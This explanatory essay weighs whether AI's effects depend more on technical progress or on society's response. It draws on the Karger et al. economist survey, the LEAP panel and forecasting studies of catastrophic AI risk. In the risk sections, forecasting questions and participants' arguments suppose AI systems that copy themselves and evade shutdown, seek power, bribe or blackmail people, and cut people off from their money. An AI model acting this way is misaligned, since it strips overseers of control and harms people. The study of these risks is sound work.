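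Patel put the challenge to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview. According to the notes published as *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, Amodei said that AI's abilities are growing steeply and that its spread through the economy follows a second, slower curve. He suggested that learning on the job might be a red herring, because a model that has absorbed a huge range of material in training and can take in a million tokens (word fragments) of a project at once already covers most of what people mean by it. StationLM's *Dario Amodei — The highest-stakes financial model in history* (2026) summarises his expectation that diffusion will be fast but not instantaneous, with a "country of geniuses in a data center" arriving in one to three years.

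Amodei and Patel looked at the same firms and the same models, but Amodei saw a delay in adoption and Patel saw a defect in the models. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, gives a small example of how hard the two are to separate. It notes that Amodei had earlier updated too aggressively on progress in AI coding, "or at least on coding diffusion".

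The same ambiguity runs through Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. They present the sepsis tool as a reason why hospitals are slow to adopt AI, but the tool's failure was technical. It missed two thirds of cases, so hospitals would have been right to refuse it. Self-driving cars are a similar case. The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours of practice, so a machine that needs two decades is learning inefficiently. On this account, the delay comes from the AI's limits rather than from the difficulty of operating on real roads. A reader's comment under the group's reply objects that people may owe much of their driving skill to evolution rather than practice. Even then, the machine's shortcoming would be technical.

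Whether forecasters count reliability as technical progress or as part of society's response can change which one they find more uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a probability of 0.9 of being able to do a job in tests, 0.7 of then being reliable enough for daily use, and gives firms a probability of 0.7 of accepting a reliable system. If reliability counts as part of society's response, technical progress accounts for 9% of the variance in whether firms use AI for the job, society's response for 82%, and their interaction for 9%. If reliability counts as technical progress, the same probabilities give shares of 46%, 34% and 20%. Since technical progress means growth in what AI systems can do, it should include reliability and the ability to learn, but many arguments for slow diffusion count them as part of society's response.

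### Observations that could tell them apart

The cleanest test of whether society or the technology delays adoption would hold the AI constant. If firms keep finding more uses for a model that never improves, the delay was social, because they were slow to learn. If use stalls and then jumps when a better model arrives, in firms that have not reorganised, the old model's limitations were holding back use. AI companies replace their models so often that such a test is rarely possible, but firms that stay with one version could provide a rough test.

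Another approach is to compare users who do the same task under different rules. A freelance translator and a government translation office could use the same system, but only the office has to get it through procurement. If freelancers adopt it quickly and the office doesn't, institutional friction is the likely cause. If both hold back, even though the freelancer would earn more with a system that worked well, the system probably isn't good enough. AI companies have strong incentives to use AI, few rules in the way and plenty of expertise. When they continue to hire people for work that AI can supposedly do, the natural explanation is that AI can't yet do it well enough.

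A commentary in AI Frontiers proposes indicators that statistical agencies already collect. If adoption accelerates in regulated, labour-intensive industries such as health care, institutional barriers are weakening. If it levels off where regulation and liability are strictest, those barriers are still limiting it. The commentary also recommends tracking wages to see whether AI is learning harder tasks. Falling pay for copywriters alongside steady pay for nurses would support Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks.

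Both indicators have the same weakness. Nursing is heavily regulated and also hard for AI, so either could explain slow adoption and steady wages there. Rapid adoption by software companies would be similarly ambiguous, because they face few rules and programming is one of the things AI does best. Comparing industries can't separate the two causes, so comparisons within a single task are more useful.

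### Where the two sides agree

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They and the AI Futures Project both expect gradual change, in the sense that AI won't begin improving itself at a single moment, though the AI Futures Project adds that continuous change can still be very fast. The two sides also agree on many policies, including transparency requirements for AI companies, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies".

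The AI Futures Project comes closest to agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor on what would happen if AI stayed limited. It grants that in the world they describe, ordinary methods of control such as auditing and monitoring might work indefinitely, and doubts only that AI will remain so limited. For the group, then, most of the disagreement is about technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor make no matching concession about rapid progress, because they hold that the effects would be gradual however fast AI methods improved. To decide which side to believe, a forecaster would need to ask both how fast the economy would grow if AI could already do nearly all the work that people do.

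## What did the survey built to separate the two find?

Karger and colleagues put nearly that question to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. They asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and how the American economy would do in each case. Because the same people answered both parts, the researchers could compare disagreement about the technology with disagreement about its consequences. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about the consequences, which is the opposite of Cunningham's view. The evidence for this is good for these economists and for growth up to 2030. It is much weaker support for the idea that society's response is the larger unknown, because "consequences" here include recessions, immigration and anything else that could move the economy.

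### Who took part

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) finished, and left out 26 of those who did not meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those on the invitation list, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This weighting changed some results noticeably, such as lowering the median forecast of growth around 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. Famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, were one of the three target groups, but only two of them are in the sample.

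### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. The descriptions cover research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, and they are quite specific:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few solutions to hard problems | Largely automated laboratories make rapid advances that are improvements, not revolutions | Autonomous researchers turn years of work into days, weeks or months |
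| Freelance programming | About half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

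According to the survey's instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is adopted, and regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from using it. A capability counts only if it costs no more than a human professional's time and is about as reliable as one. Reliability is therefore part of technical progress in this survey, while other writers on slow diffusion leave open whether it belongs there.

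Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher probability, 16.1%. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

### What economists expect in each case

Respondents forecast growth, the labour-force participation rate and wealth inequality, among other outcomes. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The measure of inequality is the share of national wealth that the richest 10% of households own. These are the economists' median forecasts:

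| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2030 | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

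The growth forecasts are consistent with one another. Weighting the three conditional forecasts for 2030 by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly the overall forecast of 2.5%.

Even with rapid progress, economists expect growth that America has seen before. AI experts expect more, 5.3% around 2050, but every group's median is far below the 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss. The changes in work and wealth would be larger by historical standards. The richest tenth would hold 80% of American wealth, a share they last held in 1939. Labour force participation would fall by seven points from its February 2026 level of 62%. It would still fall by about three points under slow progress, mostly because the population is ageing, so Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall, or around 10 million workers, to AI. They add that this is not a clean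 estimate of AI's effect, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too.

Economists attributed their modest growth forecasts mainly to slow diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Others pointed to the time it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Only some of these reasons concern how society responds to AI.

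### Splitting the variance four ways

The basic variance share uses one forecaster's beliefs and one factor. Karger and colleagues had many forecasters, so they split the variance by scenario and forecaster at once.

The researchers first fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. Respondents had given low, middle and high forecasts (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) for the economy overall and for the rapid scenario, but only a middle forecast for slow and moderate progress. The researchers therefore merged those two scenarios and calculated what each person must believe about them to be consistent with their overall forecast. They then pooled everyone's beliefs, as if drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, and then an outcome from that forecaster's distribution.

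The variance of the pooled forecast has four parts:

- uncertainty within a scenario, which is how unsure each forecaster would still be after learning the scenario;
- disagreement within a scenario, which is how far forecasters' expectations would still differ if they all knew the scenario;
- uncertainty about the scenario, which comes from each forecaster not knowing which one will happen;
- disagreement about the scenario, which comes from forecasters giving the scenarios different probabilities.

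If Y is the outcome, R the scenario and I the forecaster, the four parts in the same order are

**Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|R,I)] + E[Var(E[Y|R,I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y|R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y|R] | I])**

This is the identity behind the variance share, applied twice. The paper illustrates it with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
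|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 points for growth under rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise.

The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%. Four fifths of that probability comes from A, so pooled growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for slow or moderate progress, and the overall average is 3.58%. The variance between the scenarios is 0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)², or 5.39. The total variance is 6.05, so learning the scenario would remove 89% of it.

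Most of that 89% comes from A and B each being unsure whether rapid progress will come, which accounts for 78% of the total variance. Their disagreement about its probability, 40% against 10%, accounts for the other 11%. Within the scenarios, the forecasters' uncertainty about growth accounts for 7.8% of the total, and the differences between their growth forecasts account for 3.1%.

In this example, technical progress is clearly the larger unknown, because rapid progress adds more than five points to growth and both forecasters are fairly sure about growth once they know the scenario.

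### The result for real forecasts

The economists' answers gave almost the reverse. The table shows how much of the variance in their forecasts each part accounts for:

| Forecast | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
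| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Wealth share, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Learning which scenario will happen would remove about 5% of the variance in the growth forecast for 2030. For median household income, it would remove only 0.1% for 2030 and less for 2050. In economists' disagreement about growth in 2030, the part within scenarios is more than fifty times as large as the part about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues set this comparison against Cunningham.

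The 0.3% is small because economists' differences over the probability of rapid progress have little effect on expected growth. Half of the economists put that probability between about 7% and 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth in the pooled forecasts, so a 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

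The result depends mainly on that one-point gain. The low probability of rapid progress matters much less, since the scenario would account for only about 8% of the variance even if economists put its probability at 50%. At their actual odds, it would account for half only if they believed that rapid progress adds more than four points to growth. If a forecaster expected it to add ten points and was otherwise as unsure as these economists, technical progress would account for about 85%. Most AI insiders in Cunningham's collection expect AI to add between 3 and 30 points. Anyone who shares their view of how much capable AI adds to growth should also conclude that technical progress is the larger unknown, even with the economists' low odds.

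Forecasters disagreed most about work in 2050. Disagreement within a scenario accounts for 61.7% of the variance in AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation, compared with 39.7% for economists. Superforecasters gave very different forecasts even when they assumed the same rapid progress. The 10 who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 in that scenario had a median forecast of 30% participation in 2050, and the other 22 had a median of 59%.

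Rapid progress would also make the economy harder to predict. The standard deviation of the pooled growth forecast for 2030 is 1.49 points overall, 1.36 with slow or moderate progress and 1.98 with rapid progress. For participation in 2050, it rises from 6.7 points overall to 8.2 with rapid progress. Economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. As in the worked example of capability and uptake, forecasters who learned that the technology had succeeded would be less sure of its effects.

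### What "within a scenario" contains

The first two columns of the table include everything that affects the economy except which AI scenario comes true by 2030, so they don't measure society's response alone. A financial crisis, a war or a change in immigration policy could move growth by a percentage point or more without AI playing any part. Economists would have given wide ranges for 2030 even if nobody had invented ChatGPT. The survey had no scenario in which AI stood still, so we can't subtract this other uncertainty to isolate society's response.

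The disagreement within scenarios has the same problem. Karger and colleagues describe it as disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI, but in their own breakdown most of it concerns scenarios with slow or moderate AI progress. Of the 16.1% for growth in 2030, 10.5 points come from the slow or moderate scenarios and 5.6 from the rapid one. For participation in 2050, the slow or moderate scenarios account for 32.2 of the 39.7 points. Economists do disagree more about growth under rapid progress, with more than three times the variance, but the slow or moderate scenarios count for more because economists consider them about six times as likely.

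The middle half of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 spanned 0.7 percentage points under slow progress and 1.6 under rapid progress. If the ordinary disagreement in the slow scenario is also present in the rapid one, and is independent of views on AI, it would account for roughly a fifth of the variance in the rapid-progress forecasts. The rest would then be disagreement about the effects of advanced AI, which supports the researchers' conclusion. That remainder still combines disagreement about how fast firms adopt AI, how easily one kind of work can replace another, and how much research speeds up.

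Respondents also forecast something closer to society's response, the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist. Economists' median for 2030 was 8.0% with slow progress and 24.2% with rapid progress, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. They therefore expect adoption to depend strongly on the technology, so the two unknowns are far from independent. For 2050 with rapid progress, economists expected 62% and superforecasters 33%. Respondents gave only middle forecasts on this question, so its variance can't be split in the same way.

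The survey also covered six policies, one at a time. In a rapid-progress world, economists expected a guaranteed government job to raise labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points and a universal basic income to lower it by two. That four-point difference is nearly twice the gap in participation between the slow and rapid scenarios. For growth, no policy moved the median forecast by more than 0.3 points, while the difference between slow and rapid progress was 1.3. Policy could therefore matter as much as the technology for work, but much less for growth. However, economists gave a basic income or a job guarantee less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026, so neither adds much to their present uncertainty. The survey also left out the kind of response most likely to slow AI down, such as a ban or a licensing system. The closest policy it included was a tax on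 heavy electricity use by AI.

### Technical progress hidden in the remainder

Some of the variance within scenarios also belongs to technical progress, because merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides a difference in what AI can do. If the three scenarios were treated separately, technical progress would account for about 8.5% of the variance instead of 5%, based on the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030. Economists disagreed strongly about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of their probabilities running from 17% to 60%. Counting that would raise disagreement about the scenario from 0.3% to perhaps 1 or 2%. That is still far below 16%, so merging the scenarios does not change the conclusion about growth.

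The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Two economists could agree that progress will be moderate until 2030, while one expects it to stop there and the other expects machines to do nearly all human work by 2045. Their forecasts of participation in 2050 would differ enormously, and the calculation would count this as disagreement within a scenario. Much of the 39.7% for economists and 61.7% for AI experts could therefore come from disagreement about technical progress after 2030. We can't tell how much from the published results. Economists who considered rapid progress more likely also expected more growth from it around 2050 (4.0% compared with 3.3%), but not around 2030. This would make sense if they also expected AI to keep improving after 2030, but the evidence is weak because AI experts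 showed no such pattern.

Respondents could also read the same description differently. The rapid scenario combines office work with plumbing and has no upper limit, so one person might picture AI that barely meets the description and another AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues accept that some disagreement about technology could therefore be counted as disagreement about economics, which would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They believe the effect is small because the written explanations showed similar readings. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable answer for 2030, but it doesn't help with 2050, because people who read the description identically can still expect different things from the two decades after 2030.

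### Missing answers and missing people

The researchers also dropped answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone might give a narrow range for overall growth, a 40% chance of rapid progress, and a much higher growth forecast if rapid progress happens. The last two answers imply a wider overall range than the one given, so the calculation gives the slow and moderate scenarios a negative variance, which is impossible. People who expect the scenario to make a big difference to growth are the most likely to contradict themselves this way, so dropping these answers probably lowers the share of uncertainty attributed to technical progress.

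The paper is slightly unclear about how many answers went this way. Its text gives 11–21% for economists, depending on the question, but its detailed table shows about 6–16%. For growth in 2030, the table shows 7% of economists, which is too few to overturn the result, but 22% of AI experts and 38% of the public. The share of technical progress among AI experts could therefore be noticeably higher than the published 6%.

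Few people in the sample expected extreme growth, and the method limited their influence. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% so that outliers would not dominate the pooled variance. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a middle forecast of 10% or more for growth around 2050 if progress is rapid. For them, the cap removes much of the difference they expect technology to make.

The researchers concede that their sample may not represent the strongest believers in rapid progress, and that their rapid scenario may be too mild for that group. They also think respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. The finding therefore describes disagreement among academic economists quite well, but it can't settle Cunningham's claim about the gap between economists and AI insiders, because the survey had only 27 industry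 professionals, who answered partly under a cap.

### LEAP and the panel's verdict

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, offers a partial check. It began in June 2025 and surveys its members monthly for three years. The initial panel included more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They forecast events that can be verified later and explain their reasons in writing, so the institute can eventually see who was right. It also repeats many questions to see whether members' views change.

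In February 2026 LEAP's members answered a shortened version of the survey. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% probability and slow progress 25%, compared with 10% and 40% in the main sample. Their economic forecasts hardly differed from the main sample's. The median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% overall in both groups of economists, and with rapid progress it was 3.0% in LEAP and 3.3% in the main survey. This similarity is expected, because if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points adds only a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth.

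Karger and colleagues suggest that beliefs about AI may have been speeding up over the winter, or that the two samples differ. LEAP also included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main survey. These computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% in 2030 with rapid progress and participation of only 50% in 2050, so the size of the effect depends on which experts are surveyed.

The wording of the scenario question is another problem. LEAP originally asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, and critics objected that they were predicted vote shares. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and someone for whom 30% is only a best guess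 would also both answer 30%. The institute accepted the objection and reworded its report.

The later survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be the expert panel's most common choice. The answers are real probabilities, but of how the panel would judge the technology rather than of the state of the technology itself. The instructions told respondents to allow for how much the experts might disagree about the same level of AI. If AI outperforms every programmer in 2030 but robots still can't wash dishes, the panel's choice would depend on how much weight its members gave to each. Members might also be reluctant to call progress rapid if the economy had barely changed, in which case society's response would influence a measure meant to exclude it.

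The middle half of LEAP's economists put slow progress between 15% and 40%, a narrower range than the main survey's 17% to 60%. This suggests that some of LEAP's members may still have read the February question in the old way, as asking them to predict vote shares. People predicting vote shares would be expected to give less extreme answers, since a panel is rarely unanimous. If some members did read the question that way, part of the apparent rise in the odds of rapid progress came from the wording.

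### Which descriptions AI has already met

Respondents answered before most of the progress of 2026. When the survey began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete more than half the time took professionals a little over two hours. By late 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The slow scenario's description of programming, in which AI can complete half of all one-day freelance jobs, therefore looks out of date four years early. The moderate scenario sets a much harder test, since AI must complete almost all jobs of up to five days.

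The research descriptions are harder to check. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new, workable solutions to difficult problems, while in the rapid one it shortens research in general from years to months or less. Striking results in one field would rule out the slow description for that field but wouldn't show that AI had sped up research everywhere.

The moderate scenario requires a robot that can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. Success at programming or research is no evidence that a robot can do this, so a panel that gave robotics much weight could still choose the slow scenario in 2030.

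If the economists ruled out slow progress and split its probability between the other two scenarios in proportion to their current probabilities, the probability of rapid progress would rise from 14% to about 23%. Technical progress would still account for only about 4% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030, because they expect growth to be 0.7 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with moderate progress.

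## Does the answer change when the outcome is catastrophe?

Forecasts of economic growth are a poor guide to whether AI will kill most people or permanently take control from them. Growth could stay ordinary while one company built a system it couldn't control, or rise sharply because firms everywhere trusted AI enough to use it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 forecasters how a year of world growth above 15% before 2070 would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Ten said it would raise their estimates, eight said it would lower them, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful systems, while others thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come.

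Technical questions matter more in forecasts of catastrophe than in economists' growth forecasts. But forecasters disagree less about how soon AI will do most mental work than about whether it will stay under control afterwards. Society's response is also harder to separate from the technology, because in many accounts a catastrophe requires both a dangerous system and people who fail to stop it.

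### Sceptics and concerned experts

The institute ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

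Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, calls and online debate, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for such a large gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or reasoned differently about the future in general. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The other three explanations bear more directly on the split between technology and society.

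### Which answers would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas for short-term questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasts of about ten minutes each and four of about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

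Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at *p* and gives an event probability *c*. The risk would be *p₁* if the event happened and *p₀* if it didn't. The share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average, is

**[c · D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) · D(p₀, p)] / H(p)**

Here D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far a new estimate q is from the old estimate p, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the forecaster's initial uncertainty. The researchers call the numerator "value of information", although it measures a change in belief rather than an improvement in a decision.

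In one of their examples, a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. That risk estimate would be 28% if this happened and 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens would remove 2.1% of the forecaster's uncertainty by this measure, and its variance share would be 2.2%.

The table gives each group's median share for some of the questions, all about events by 2030:

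| Event | Kind | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | Others' opinions | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | Others' opinions | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Social | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Technical | 1.51% | 0.01% |
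| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Technical | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The US and China join an international AI safety body | Social | 0.71% | 0.03% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Social | 0.67% | 0.01% |
| The US adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies | Social | 0.44% | 0.02% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | Both | 0.38% | 0.04% |
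| An enforced international pause halts AI research for six months | Social | 0.27% | 0% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | Technical | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US requires testing before release | Social | 0% | 0% |

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The testers in the table are METR or a similar organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities.

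Each group would learn most from finding out whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. These two questions are neither technical nor social, because a change of mind could reflect news of any kind. Among the other questions, the technical ones were generally more informative than the social ones. No social question removed more than 0.03% of the median sceptic's uncertainty. The most informative social question for the concerned group was about war, which isn't a response to AI as such.

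An event with a low share can still have a large effect. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% with a six-month pause and about 22% without one, but gave the pause a 5% chance. Sceptics would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities in the table, but they gave that finding a 1% chance.

Answering any one of these questions would settle little. If each participant learned the answer to the question that mattered most to them, the median concerned participant would lose 5.3% of their uncertainty and the median sceptic 9.5%. The METR question would bring the groups closest together, but its answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events by 2030 explain little of the disagreement about 2100. They didn't ask what participants would believe after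 several surprises at once, so a run of related events could matter more than these figures suggest. Most of the questions also scored too close together for their ranking to be distinguished from chance.

Even a mathematical breakthrough by AI would hardly change either group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Participants estimated the chance that AI would by 2030 solve an open problem from David Hilbert's list, a Millennium Prize Problem or the Collatz conjecture. The concerned group put it at 10% and the sceptics at 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% with such a solution and about 24% without, and the sceptics' was 0.12% with and 0.10% without.

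### Policy news that participants had not expected to matter

The low shares for policy may understate how much society's response matters to the concerned group. During the project, which began shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, six of the group's 11 members lowered their estimates of catastrophe and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely than before. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and wrote, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

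Rosenberg and colleagues note that this is in tension with the forecasts, in which the concerned group had expected little change in policy. People who leave society's response out of their reasoning will report little uncertainty about it.

How people expect society to respond also affects how they interpret technical news. If METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, eight of the 11 concerned participants would be more worried and three would be less worried. Those three argued, among other things, that a clear warning would bring a policy response, or that careful testing was itself a good sign.

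Forecasts of catastrophe after two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, were even less stable. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The risk probably depends on whether people would act in time after the first disaster, which a forecaster can easily overlook in ten minutes.

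### The longer run

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 160, so their forecasts of whether such AI will arrive can't explain the gap.

The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

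Part of this disagreement is therefore about adoption. In growth forecasts, slow adoption delays the benefits that economists want to predict, but the sceptics here see it as one of the things that keeps people safe. The concerned group thought that human-level AI would soon speed up its own improvement, and that it could act on the world through computers or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. If so, slow adoption by hospitals, for example, would not keep people safe.

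Most of the written arguments about risk concerned one of four questions: how quickly AI would become capable enough, how often AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and whether people would respond adequately. The first two are technical. The third is mostly technical, but it also depends on how people are spread around the world and whether they could isolate themselves in time.

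Only the last is plainly social, and the groups cited different precedents for it. Sceptics expected developers to build in safeguards and governments to restrict AI after early harms, as regulators had slowed self-driving cars. One sceptic cited a "warning paradox", in which high estimates of the risk prompt the work that reduces it. Concerned participants replied that governments had managed nuclear weapons and climate change badly, that regulation usually follows an accident, and that companies and states have strong incentives to be less cautious than their rivals.

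The lists of arguments don't measure how much each issue contributes to the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues single out timing and dangerous goals as the main themes, which makes the disagreement look more technical than social. But sceptics seem to rely more on society's response than the concerned group does. Some sceptics named it as their main disagreement, while no concerned participant named policy.

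Some of the gap between the two groups is about when a catastrophe would happen and what counts as one. The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

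All of this comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. There is also no evidence that anyone can accurately forecast technological change over such long periods, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters to find better short-term questions. A conditional tree starts from an outcome, in this case AI reducing the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, and traces the events that would make it more or less likely. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might say that one event by 2030 would raise it to 10%, and that another by 2050 would then raise it to 30%.

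The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how it would change their estimate of extinction. These five questions removed the largest average share of their uncertainty:

| Question | Year | Kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | Both | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, votes or other basic rights | 2030 | Both | 3.55% |
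| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI | 2030 | Social (adoption) | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power | 2050 | Both | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | Technical | 1.37% |

The event in the top question combines a technical failure with a social one. If AI killed many people and governments then contained it, a forecaster might reasonably become less worried. The next question is similar. Its conditions would be met if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. That would probably happen only if a government or its banks had given the systems that power and nobody had taken it back.

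For comparison, the researchers took popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The best of these removed only 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Of the platform questions, 48% concerned the acceleration of AI and 7% concerned harms from it, compared with 36% and 20% of the interview questions. Social, political and economic questions were more common on the platforms, at 33% against 24%. The platforms therefore neglected the specific ways AI could do harm rather than society in general.

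Experts and superforecasters valued somewhat different questions. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about alignment, such as whether by 2070 anyone would have built a highly general AI system that passed strict alignment tests. The evidence for this difference is weak because the groups were small and many of the experts already thought the risk was high. Anyone can now use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast extinction depending on whether each of four of the most informative events happens.

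### Carlsmith's six premises

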